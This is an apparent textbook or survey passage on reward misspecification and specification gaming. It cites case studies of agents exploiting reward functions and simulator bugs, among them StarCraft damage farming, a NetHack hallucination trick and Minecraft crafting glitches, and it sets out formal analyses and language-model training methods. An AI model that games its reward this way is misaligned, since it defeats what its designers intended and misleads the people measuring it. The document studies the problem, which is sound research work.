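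The test is less conclusive when the human gets the higher return, because the learning algorithm and the reward can both be at fault. Suppose the boat in the simplified race has learned to circle clumsily and hits a target only every 15 steps. Its return is about 7.1, and a person who finishes the race gets 8.2, so the engineers would conclude that the learning algorithm is at fault. If they improve the algorithm, the boat will learn to hit a target every 5 steps and its return will rise to 20.4, so they would have to repeat the test after every improvement.

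### Flawed scoring rules

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm was not touching the block. Picking the block up and placing it is fairly difficult, so the agent flipped it over, which also raised its bottom face. A fuller rule would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. It is easy to leave out one of these conditions before the flipped block makes it obvious.

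A case in the strategy game StarCraft II has the same structure as the boat race. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a benchmark, a team of agents fights small battles. Its designers rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields, which some enemies can regrow. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, reports in an account collected by Dharna and colleagues that the agents let these enemies recover and then damaged them again instead of killing them. Killing such an enemy would have ended the reward from damaging it, which could otherwise continue for as long as the battle lasted.

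Researchers sometimes train on a score they know is only a rough substitute for the goal. In the game NetHack, a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are too rare to train on. Researchers therefore usually train on the game score, which also counts killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there.

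### Exploited simulators

In other cases the reward describes the intended result reasonably well, but the simulation lets the agent reach it in a way the designers never considered. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot that learned to hook its legs together and slide along the ground instead of walking.

Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek with movable boxes, ramps and walls. The hiders got a reward for staying hidden and the seekers for finding them, which matched the aim of the game reasonably well. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents propel themselves even when they weren't standing on the ground. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, which sent it through the outer wall, where the seekers couldn't use it.

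The StarCraft benchmark had a similar problem. In early experiments without the extra reward for damage, the agents' rewards rose and the researchers thought training was going well. Jakob Foerster recalls that they then watched the agents play and found that the agents had left the area in which they controlled their units. StarCraft's own computer player, which is fairly competent, then took over and fought the battle for them.

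The researchers fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary. Dharna and colleagues note that if the researchers had instead penalised the agents for leaving the area, the case would have counted as a flawed reward. They call the distinction between a simulator bug and a flawed reward fuzzy. In a Markov decision process, a simulator bug is part of the transition function, so the agent learns the true values for the world as programmed, including its bugs. Changing either the reward or the transition function could make the intended behaviour optimal.

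The distinction matters more when an agent has to work outside its simulator. David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a neural network that had learned to imitate the shooting game Doom. The agent found ways of moving that stopped the imitated monsters from firing, sometimes for an entire run. The real game doesn't work like this, so such a policy does well in the simulator and badly outside it. Ng's first check would identify this fault. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best performers and varies them without learning any value estimates, so an agent can game a specification even when it has no such estimates.

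### Do better learners find more loopholes?

Krakovna and colleagues attribute specification gaming to mistakes in how the task is set up, including the simulated environment, rather than to flaws in the learning algorithm. They say gaming can even be a good sign when someone is testing an algorithm on a benchmark, since the agent has found a new way to earn the reward. They also expect the problem to grow, because a better algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a weaker one would miss.

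One NetHack experiment fits this prediction. The task was to find the Oracle, a character who lives between the fourth and ninth levels of the dungeon, and earlier methods had often failed. A new agent, which also received rewards based on a language model's assessment of progress, was counted as succeeding in 40% of its attempts. The researchers found that it never left the first level. It hunted for a yellow mold and ate it, which made its character hallucinate, so every monster on the screen kept changing its appearance. Often, a monster next to the agent eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward program counted this as success.

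No earlier method tested on the task had found this trick. The researchers suspect that the extra rewards led their agent to explore rarer parts of the game. This single experiment doesn't show how often better exploration uncovers a loophole.

Better learning can also remove an exploit, if another policy earns more reward. OpenAI researchers trained an agent in Minecraft by having it imitate videos of human players, then rewarding it for obtaining items. The agent found that if it clicked on a recipe and closed its inventory quickly enough, the item appeared in the inventory without being crafted. The agent earned the reward for the item but couldn't use it to make anything else, so an agent that kept doing this missed the larger rewards for more advanced tools.

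A version of the agent with extra training on the opening minutes of human games avoided this trap. Dharna and colleagues describe the original failure as reward hacking, but it resembles Jueng's pit at +5 more than his pit at +20. The reward program contained a mistake, but exploiting it earned less than playing properly, so an agent that learned the game well enough would stop exploiting it.

### How common is specification gaming?

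The collections contain many cases, but they can't be used to calculate how often failures occur, because the cases were not randomly sampled. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) asked for stories on the mailing lists of researchers who use evolutionary algorithms. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 as "greatest hits", some of which are welcome surprises rather than failures. Krakovna and colleagues had gathered around 60 examples of specification gaming by 2020 from existing lists and new contributions. The 2026 collection has 26 anecdotes, 16 of them newly documented by the researchers involved, and it also includes successes such as AlphaGo's famous 37th move against Lee Sedol.

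None of the three gives the number of training projects that went as planned. Sixty cases in 100 projects would make the problem routine, but 60 in a million would make it rare. The selection also favours surprising and entertaining behaviour. When a slightly wrong reward makes an agent perform slightly worse than its designers hoped, the case is less likely to be reported, although such cases may be far more common than dramatic failures.

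The collections also probably miss many cases. Lehman and colleagues point out that researchers usually treat these episodes as obstacles, so they fix the bug, restart the experiment and leave the story out of the paper. Other researchers may never notice that anything went wrong. The StarCraft researchers discovered the problem at the boundary only because they watched the battles.

Adding the collections together would count some cases twice, such as CoastRunners, which is in both the 2020 and 2026 collections. The collections also share authors. Victoria Krakovna co-wrote the 2020 and 2026 collections, and Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune co-wrote those from 2018 and 2026. Details also change when cases are retold. OpenAI describes the points for targets in CoastRunners as the game's own scoring, whereas Krakovna and colleagues present them as an extra reward meant to guide the agent towards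 the finish.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is common in modern AI, and say that experienced developers have learned to expect exploitable loopholes in most reward functions. The developers may well be right, but 26 selected anecdotes can't show that most reward functions have loopholes. The anecdotes are better evidence that specification gaming occurs in very different tasks and that experts often fail to foresee it, because one well-documented case in each kind of task is enough to show this.

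Measuring how often reward hacking occurs requires a fixed set of tasks and a way to recognise hacking in every run. Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, applied automatic detectors to 15,247 training episodes from 15 environments and five learning algorithms. The frequency of hacking varied with how often the reward arrived and how closely it matched the intended objective. Of the episodes the detectors flagged, 78.4% involved hacking, and the detectors found 81.7% of all real cases. False alarms and missed cases nearly cancel out, so 100 flagged episodes would correspond to about 96 real cases.

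That balance would not hold where hacking is rarer. Suppose a fifth of the episodes in the study involved hacking. If the same detectors ran on tasks where only one episode in 100 did, about 13% of their flags would be correct. The choice of environments also matters, since the 15 were a mix of custom-built environments and standard benchmarks, which may have more or fewer loopholes than the tasks companies train agents on. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a study of language models, avoids detector errors by using environments where a program can verify each hack with certainty. A rate measured this way shows how often a model exploits the loopholes in those environments, but not how many ordinary reward functions contain one.

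## How much can a small error in the reward function cost?

An agent that maximises the written reward will do nearly as well as possible on the intended one if the two are close in every situation. If they are close only on average, the agent may achieve nothing its designers wanted. To measure the loss, we have to assume that a reward function could express the intended objective, which is not always true.

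### When the error is small everywhere

Suppose the written and intended rewards never differ by more than ε. For any policy, the two expected returns then differ by at most ε on the first step, γε on the second, and so on:

$$\varepsilon + \gamma\varepsilon + \gamma^2\varepsilon + \cdots = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

Let *J*(π) be the expected return of a policy under the intended reward and *Ĵ*(π) its expected return under the written one. Let π\* be the best policy under the intended reward and π̂ the best under the written one. Then

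$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \hat J(\hat\pi) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; \hat J(\pi^*) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \;\ge\; J(\pi^*) - \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The middle step holds because no policy beats π̂ under the written reward. The other two steps use the bound on the difference between the returns. Training on the written reward instead of the true one therefore lowers the true return by at most 2ε / (1 − γ), or 2ε per step. If the agent falls short of the best written return by δ, the bound increases by δ.

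With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100. If the written reward is always within ε = 0.01 of the intended reward, the agent loses at most 2. The bound can't be improved. Suppose an agent chooses between two jobs that it will repeat forever. The written reward is 0.50 for both, but the intended rewards are 0.51 and 0.49. The agent has no reason to prefer the better job, and if it takes the worse one it loses exactly 2.

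The condition is hard to meet because a large error in a single state violates it. If the written reward is wrong by 0.5 in one state, the bound allows a loss of 100, which is all the value available.

### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a task has a million states, and the written reward is correct in all but one. Doing the task as intended yields 0.5 per step under both the written and intended rewards. The agent can stay in the faulty state indefinitely, where the written reward is 1 per step but the intended reward is 0. The average error over all states is one millionth.

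With γ = 0.99, doing the intended task has a return of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. Staying in the faulty state has a return of 100 under the written reward function, or 100 × 0.99<sup>*k*</sup> if the agent must first travel *k* steps without reward. This is 50.5 for 68 steps and just under 50 for 69, so the agent will travel up to 68 steps to reach the faulty state, and the intended return will fall from 50 to 0. With γ = 0.999, it would travel up to 692 steps.

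The number of starting points that close depends on how the states connect. On a square grid of a million cells, fewer than 1% of the cells lie within 68 steps of any given cell. But if each state leads to two new ones, 20 steps are enough to reach more than a million states.

Testing is unlikely to reveal the fault. An engineer who checked 10,000 states at random would have a 1% chance of finding it. Watching an agent that does the intended task would not help either, since it never visits the faulty state.

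The average fails because training changes which states matter. For any policy, the difference between the written and intended returns is the error in each state and action, weighted by how often the policy goes there:

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F_\pi(s,a)\,\big[\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)\big]$$

Here *F* is the discounted visit count, so later visits count for less. For the honest worker, this difference is 0. Once the agent finds the faulty state, it spends nearly all its time there, so almost every reward it receives is wrong.

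Learned rewards have the same weakness. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a reward learned from human preferences as a weighted sum of true acceptability, *q*, and a spurious feature, *u*, that people happened to favour in the training data:

$$r = w\,q + (1-w)\,u$$

If *q* and *u* both lie between 0 and 1, the response with the highest reward is at most (1 − *w*) / *w* less acceptable than the most acceptable one. This limit is 0.11 when *w* is 0.9, but it rises to 1, the whole range, when *w* is 0.5. The paper also gives a constructed example in which training lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive before training.

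### Rewards that can conflict

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving the written return could never make the intended return worse. They call two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. A tie under one reward doesn't count as a conflict.

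The paper's example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse, so this pair of reward functions is hackable. If the written reward counts the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen, no two sets of rooms produce such a conflict.

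That second result depends on the robot making a definite choice about each room. Suppose it can also clean the attic with probability 0.5. This policy has an expected written reward and an expected intended reward of 0.5 each. Cleaning only the kitchen has a written reward of 0 and an intended reward of 1, so the pair is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite Markov decision process. When the agent can follow any stochastic policy, meaning one that may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one of them is trivial, giving every policy the same expected return.

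The argument is simplest if a policy may depend on the past. Suppose two non-trivial rewards never conflict. Then some policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. The agent can mix these two by tossing a weighted coin at the start to choose which to follow. Under each reward, any other policy ties with some mixture, though the mixtures may differ. Suppose a policy ties with a mixture that has a 40% chance of choosing the best policy under the first reward, and with one that has a 60% chance under the second. A mixture with a 50% chance is then better than that policy under the first reward and worse under the second, which is a conflict. The two percentages must therefore be equal for every policy, so both rewards rank all policies identically.

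A policy that depends only on the current state cannot use this coin toss. For such policies, Skalse and colleagues use the fact that the return is a weighted sum of visit counts. Small changes to the action probabilities can shift the visit counts in any direction the environment allows. Unless the two rewards increase in the same direction, some shift will raise one return and lower the other.

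The theorem still holds if the agent considers only policies whose return under the written reward is close to the best possible, or only policies that are almost deterministic, because it can still adjust the probabilities slightly. The theorem doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, such as all deterministic policies, if at least two of them have different visit counts. Every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Gradually changing the original reward until it is about to reverse the order of two policies produces such a partner. At that point the changed reward ranks the two policies equally, which is not a conflict.

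Hackability does not depend on how large the loss is or whether training will ever reach the harmful policy. A written reward that differs from the intended one by at most a millionth is usually hackable, yet at γ = 0.99 the loss is at most 0.0002. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict and note that some conflicts are harmless. For example, a dishwashing robot could in principle earn a low written reward by solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to learn to do so.

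They also suggest that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable with respect to people's broader values. This follows from the theorem, but it is less alarming than it sounds, because almost any two different rewards are hackable with respect to each other.

### Confusing a useful step with the goal

In some environments, a modest error in one state's reward produces the worst possible behaviour. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study what happens when someone writing a reward function partly confuses reward with value, so the agent is rewarded for being in states that only lead to a reward later.

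The example has three states. The agent starts in a common state with a reward of 0. Each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, *p*, and takes the agent to an intermediate state with a reward of −1. From there it can stay or go on to the goal, which has a large reward, *M*. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state. The designers want the highest average reward per step.

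With *p* = 0.01 and *M* = 20, the agent needs 100 attempts on average to leave the common state, so a full cycle takes 102 steps and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. This is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the agent gets by staying in the intermediate state forever.

Suppose the written reward is 93% intended reward and 7% value. The value in the table is the total advantage of being in a state over being in the common state.

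| State | Intended reward | Value | Written reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate | −1 | 18.6 | 0.37 |
| Goal | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 |

The intermediate state is almost as valuable as the goal because the agent has already finished the slow part. With 7% of that value added to the reward, staying there yields 0.37 per step, while completing the cycle yields 0.20. The best policy under the written reward is therefore to enter the intermediate state and stay there, which is the worst policy under the intended reward.

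In this version, the switch happens once value is about 6.1% of the written reward. With *M* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.001, it happens at about 0.2%. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however slight, leads to this outcome when *M* is large enough and *p* is small enough.

The largest error in the table is 1.37, so the bound of 2ε allows a loss of about 2.7 per step. The actual loss is 1.19, which is consistent with the bound. The error is small compared with the reward of 20, but the agent can collect that reward only about once every 100 steps. A designer should therefore compare an error with what the agent can earn per step, not with the largest reward in the task.

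Designers can introduce this confusion deliberately, by rewarding progress so that the agent learns faster. People can also introduce it when they supply preferences. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may enjoy vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. Marklund and colleagues analyse a standard method for learning rewards from such choices, which assumes that people consider only the immediate reward. If people instead compare single steps by where they lead, the method learns the value function, up to a constant, instead of the reward function.

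The longer 2025 version by Marklund and colleagues gives an example from an earlier experiment with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. An agent trained on a learned reward had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but stayed on the top rung indefinitely. It could keep collecting the learned reward there, whereas completing the level would have ended the game.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of confusion is probably too restrictive for real settings. They expect problems where the agent can rarely revisit highly rewarded states but can easily stay in a state that is useful only as a step towards them. A designer can check for both conditions before adding a reward for progress.

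### Do more capable agents lose more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran one of the first systematic experiments on this question. They used the Atari game Riverraid and simulations of road traffic, a COVID epidemic and blood glucose control. For each, they wrote a formula to represent the intended objective, trained agents on a different formula, and scored the agents with the first. They tested nine training rewards in total, with three types of error.

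| Type of error | Example | Rewards tested | Rewards that caused misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| A different measure of the same aim | Average speed instead of journey time | 4 | 3 |
| Too narrow a scope | Speed measured only near a junction | 1 | 1 |

In experiments that varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000, larger networks generally earned a higher written reward and a lower intended one. In four of the five misaligned cases, the intended reward fell suddenly at a certain network size because the agent switched to a different strategy.

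One of these cases involved cars joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys, but the reward they wrote used average speed. Small networks let the cars they controlled join the traffic, which slowed the other vehicles a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, which can raise the average speed. Suppose 20 cars are travelling at 30 metres per second and one more is waiting to join. If it joins and everyone slows to 27, the average speed is 27. If it stops, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

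Greater capability didn't always do harm. In Riverraid, the intended objective was the game score, but one hard-coded reward function rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and usually scored more points by passing checkpoints.

Pan and colleagues also tested other measures of capability. In Riverraid, longer training on a reward that penalised jerky movement too little first raised the intended reward and then lowered it. The paper does not count this reward among the five misaligned ones, however. Finer control of the cars' acceleration reduced the intended reward in the traffic simulation, and more testing for infections reduced it slightly in the epidemic simulation. The written reward hardly changed in these last two experiments, so they are weaker evidence that better optimisation caused the loss.

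The researchers designed the nine errors themselves, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real rewards fail. The experiments do show that a good result with a small network may not carry over to a larger one. The written and intended rewards were also strongly correlated in most cases, so a high correlation did not make a reward safe.

### Goodhart's law

The pattern of improvement followed by decline is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A small calculation reproduces the pattern. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions with written rewards of 0, 0.9 and 1 and intended rewards of 0, 0.9 and 0. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*r*/τ), where *r* is the action's written reward and τ is a temperature. A lower temperature means stronger optimisation.

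| Temperature | Average written reward | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very high (random choice) | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first, stronger optimisation mainly lowers the probability of the first action, which scores 0 under both rewards. After that, it mainly shifts probability from the second action to the third, which scores higher only under the written reward.

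In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in small artificial tasks: grids, a cliff, branching trees and decision processes with random transitions. In each task they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the intended reward, and blended it with the other in ten proportions to produce written rewards. They computed policies by value iteration at increasing levels of optimisation, so errors in learned values could not explain the results.

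The intended return rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The researchers counted any drop, however small, so this figure doesn't measure how serious the typical loss was. Random reward functions also differ from those people write, whose errors may be rarer or more systematic. The drop was less severe for agents with short horizons, which fits the faulty-state example, where a larger γ made longer detours worthwhile.

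Karwowski and colleagues explain the sudden changes geometrically. The visit counts of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces and corners, and each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Because the return is a weighted sum of visit counts, some corner always has the highest return. As the error in the reward grows, the same corner stays best until the error passes a threshold, and then a different corner becomes best. In the three-state example, the best corner changes when the error passes 6.1%.

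Findings for other kinds of agent are mixed. According to Karwowski and colleagues, Leo Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall in language models trained on learned rewards, but the fall was gentler when the reward model was larger or had more training data. In individual cases, better exploration helped a NetHack agent find a loophole, while better training led a Minecraft agent away from one. More capability is therefore dangerous mainly when the highest-scoring strategy under the written reward is harmful and a weaker agent would miss it.

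### When is a loss a catastrophe?

The bound 2ε / (1 − γ) is relative to the best possible policy. An agent can fall far short of that policy and still be useful, or at least harmless. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) propose two other points of comparison in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*.

The baseline value, *V*<sub>0</sub>, is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. An agent that does worse than this has done harm. The orthogonal value, *V*<sub>⊥</sub>, is the expected return when the state of the world has nothing to do with what people want. Formally, it comes from the sequence of states with the simplest possible description that is independent of the intended reward. Performance *V* is catastrophic to degree η, a number between 0 and 1, if

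$$V \le \eta\,V_\perp + (1-\eta)\,V_0$$

In one example, a 48 × 48 grid has one place people like and one they dislike, and people have been moving the state towards the place they like. With γ = 0.9, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. An agent with an expected return of 3.9 would undo half the benefit, so its performance is catastrophic to degree 0.5.

The definition distinguishes two failures from earlier in this section. The agent that moved to the faulty state had an intended return of 0. If nobody would have done the work without the agent, the baseline is also 0, and the agent is useless but harmless. If people would have done the work themselves for a return of 50, using the agent loses all of that benefit. In the three-state example, an agent that stayed in the common state would average 0, so one that averages −1 is worse than doing nothing.

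Calling an outcome a "catastrophe" still takes some judgement, because the scale is relative. Marklund and colleagues admit that nobody would call losing the benefits in their grid a catastrophe, and they use a Minecraft city to make their case. A world of a billion randomly filled blocks would almost certainly contain none of the buildings that players had spent years on. It would also be far better than a city designed to be as horrible as possible, which is why they reject the worst possible outcome as a reference point. The orthogonal value would be very hard to calculate for the real world, and it also depends partly on the language used to measure simplicity.

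### Does a safe reward need an impossible amount of detail?

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), from the same group, presents a much stronger theorem about rewards that depend only on outcomes, whatever actions led to them. It argues that if such a reward is fixed in advance and the agent is capable enough, the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to avoid catastrophe.

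This paper measures catastrophe differently, using as its lower reference point the result of fully optimising a reward unrelated to human preferences. Its authors later abandoned that approach because it assumes something about what an agent optimising that reward would achieve.

In the simplest version, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and a fraction *q* of outcomes are safe. The agent can bring about any particular outcome only with probability *a*, and the designer doesn't know in advance which ones will be possible. For the agent to end in a safe outcome with probability *v*, the written reward must contain at least this many bits of information about the intended one:

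$$\frac{1}{a}\left[\,v\log_2\frac{v}{q} + (1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\,\right]$$

The term in brackets measures how hard it is to pick out safe outcomes. The factor 1/*a* appears because the designer needs a long list of alternatives in case the preferred outcomes turn out to be impossible. An ordinary agent with no knowledge of the environment may be safe under the same conditions, because it lacks the skill to produce an extreme outcome.

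If one outcome in 1,000 is safe, one in a billion is attainable and the required probability is a half, the formula gives about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot to write by hand but small for a training dataset. The requirement becomes impractical only if safe outcomes are far rarer or each outcome is far harder to attain. The paper suggests that describing one outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of these descriptions. But a designer can identify an outcome as safe without describing it completely.

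The theorem also assumes that learning whether one outcome is good gives the designer no information about any other. Real reward functions rely on outcomes being related, since a rule like "the power stays on" applies to an enormous number of possible futures at once. An extension of the theorem allows outcomes within a group to share the same reward, but the groups must still be independent of one another. Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping would barely reduce the number of contingencies. Their argument assumes that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. If a group is large and varied, a capable agent can probably attain at least one outcome in it, so the designer would need far fewer alternatives.

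Two more assumptions are that the agent knows the environment perfectly and that it finds the policy with the highest expected written reward. Current agents do neither in complex tasks, as their failures on long sequences of actions show. Many also stop learning before deployment and then follow a fixed policy, so they no longer optimise the reward. The authors acknowledge this and leave open whether such a system could still act as if pursuing an objective.

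The assumption that the reward stays fixed holds for a hard-coded reward during a single training run, but it usually fails over a whole project because designers watch the agent and correct the program. Designers also know a good deal about the environment when they first write the reward, whereas the theorem assumes they know only what the intended reward contains.

For agents with limited capability, the paper proves that even a reward with very little information can improve on an uninformed policy, if the agent optimises it weakly enough and some uninformed policies are better than others. The theorem shows only that a suitable reward and level of optimisation exist, not how to find them, and the improvement may be tiny.

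## What happens when language models are trained on rule-based rewards?

Language models learn much of their skill at mathematics and programming from verifiable rewards, which are hard-coded checks of their answers and code. These rewards are harder to fool than learned ones, but a program can pass its tests without doing what the test writers wanted, and training still reinforces it.

### Scoring answers with a rule

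For a language model, the state is the question plus everything the model has written so far, and each action adds one token. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete. Developers usually set γ to 1, so the return is the final score. If that score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the true value of a half-written answer is the probability that the model will finish it correctly.

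*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with rule-based rewards alone. One reward checked mathematics answers against a reference and ran code on test cases. A second, with equal weight, checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers, but no rule scored the reasoning itself. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

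DeepSeek's developers chose rules over a learned reward model because they had seen models exploit learned rewards during large-scale training. Retraining a reward model would also have used a lot of computing power and complicated the process. They later used learned reward models to make DeepSeek-R1 helpful and harmless, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on those rewards could lead to reward hacking.

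Rules can score only some tasks. DeepSeek's developers left mathematical proofs out of the training data because it is difficult to check whether a proof is correct, and they had no reliable rule for judging writing. The accuracy rule also did not penalize mixing languages, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same piece of reasoning. To discourage this in DeepSeek-R1, they added another hard-coded reward based on the proportion of words in the target language. This made the reasoning easier to read but made the model slightly worse at its tasks.

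### Comparing attempts instead of learning values

DeepSeek trained both models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model answers the same question several times, and the training program compares each attempt's reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here *G* is the number of attempts and *A* is the advantage. The advantage replaces the TD error in an actor-critic update, so attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. The method also limits how much one update can change the probabilities, and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

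Suppose 2 of 8 attempts pass, and a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each pass has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. These advantages depend heavily on how many attempts pass.

| Passes out of 8 | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
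| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When few attempts at a question succeed, training strongly reinforces the ones that do. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the rewards are identical and the model learns nothing from that question. DeepSeek used 16 attempts per question and 32 questions in each training step.

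The group average provides one of a critic's estimates, the value of the question alone, with none of the answer written. It takes much less computation than a critic, which is usually about as large as the language model itself and so takes up a great deal of memory. Guo and colleagues also argue that a critic's task is inherently hard when the only reward comes at the end. A model that reasons at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so it may be hard to predict the final answer from a partial one.

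The usual alternative with a critic is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). It calculates each token's advantage by adding up the later TD errors, each multiplied by λ once for every token of distance. In DeepSeek's own comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with the common setting λ = 0.95 but came close to it with λ = 1, probably because the answers are long. With λ = 0.95, a TD error 100 tokens later has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, so the final reward hardly affects the early tokens' updates, which depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates. With λ = 1, the later estimates cancel and the advantage is the final reward minus the critic's estimate at that token.

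### What is lost without step-by-step values

Under GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model reasons correctly for a page and then makes a mistake in the last line, every token on the page gets −0.58. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of how training assigns credit, calls this the coarsest form of credit.

The updates still point in roughly the right direction on average, because good early steps also appear in successful attempts. But the updates are noisy. Suppose the model usually passes 25% of the time, and a certain early step raises this to 30%. Attempts with that step have an average advantage of only about 0.12 (0.05 / 0.433), while the individual advantages are +1.73 or −0.58. It would take about 340 attempts containing the step before the average was two standard errors above zero. A critic with exact values would show the 0.05 gain in a single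 attempt.

Real critics are far from exact. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated the true values at several points in a model's answers by letting the model continue from each point many times. In one answer, the chance of success fell by 0.992 when the model wrongly claimed that an equation had only one solution, but the PPO critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Across many answers, the critic got the direction of change right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint evaluated and 45.91% at the last, about as good as random guessing. *OPPO* (2026) cites an earlier paper, *VinePPO*, which found that PPO's critic barely beat a random baseline on long reasoning.

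Researchers disagree about how much it matters that GRPO uses group averages instead of a critic. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from other areas of reinforcement learning that group averages generally can't replace a critic, but also an analysis in which GRPO implicitly computes something like a value. A more direct test is to build a better critic and see whether a model trained with it improves.

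### Bringing the critic back

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, attribute much of the trouble to how developers set critics up. Developers often start the critic as a copy of a reward model, which has learned to score finished answers and is biased on unfinished ones. The ByteDance researchers first trained the critic on complete returns from a fixed policy. They then used λ = 1 to train the critic, and for the policy a λ that depends on the length *l* of the answer:

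$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

If the constant α is 0.05, for example, λ is 0.98 for an answer of 1,000 tokens and 0.998 for one of 10,000. The final reward's direct influence then fades over about 50 tokens in the shorter answer and 500 in the longer one, compared with about 20 in both when λ is 0.95. The earliest tokens still depend almost entirely on the critic's estimates, so it matters that the critic learns from complete returns.

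A model trained with VAPO, which uses a critic, scored 60.4 on AIME 2024, over 10 points more than DAPO, a critic-free method, with the same starting model. Plain PPO scored about 5. However, VAPO also includes several techniques unrelated to the critic, some borrowed from DAPO, so the critic alone may not account for the 10 points.

Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, doubt that better settings are enough. They argue that some value functions need more sequential computation than an ordinary critic can do, because it reads a partial answer and produces a number in one pass through the network. In their tests, critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters had similar errors, which fits this explanation. They built a critic that reasons in writing before it rates the chance of success from 0 to 10. It picked the best of eight possible next segments 33.2%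 of the time, compared with 20.4% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for a random choice.

Prompting a strong general model is not enough to estimate these values accurately. GPT-5 had more than twice the squared error of the trained critic, even though it is presumably much better at mathematics. A value depends on the policy, so the critic has to predict what that particular policy is likely to do next, including its mistakes.

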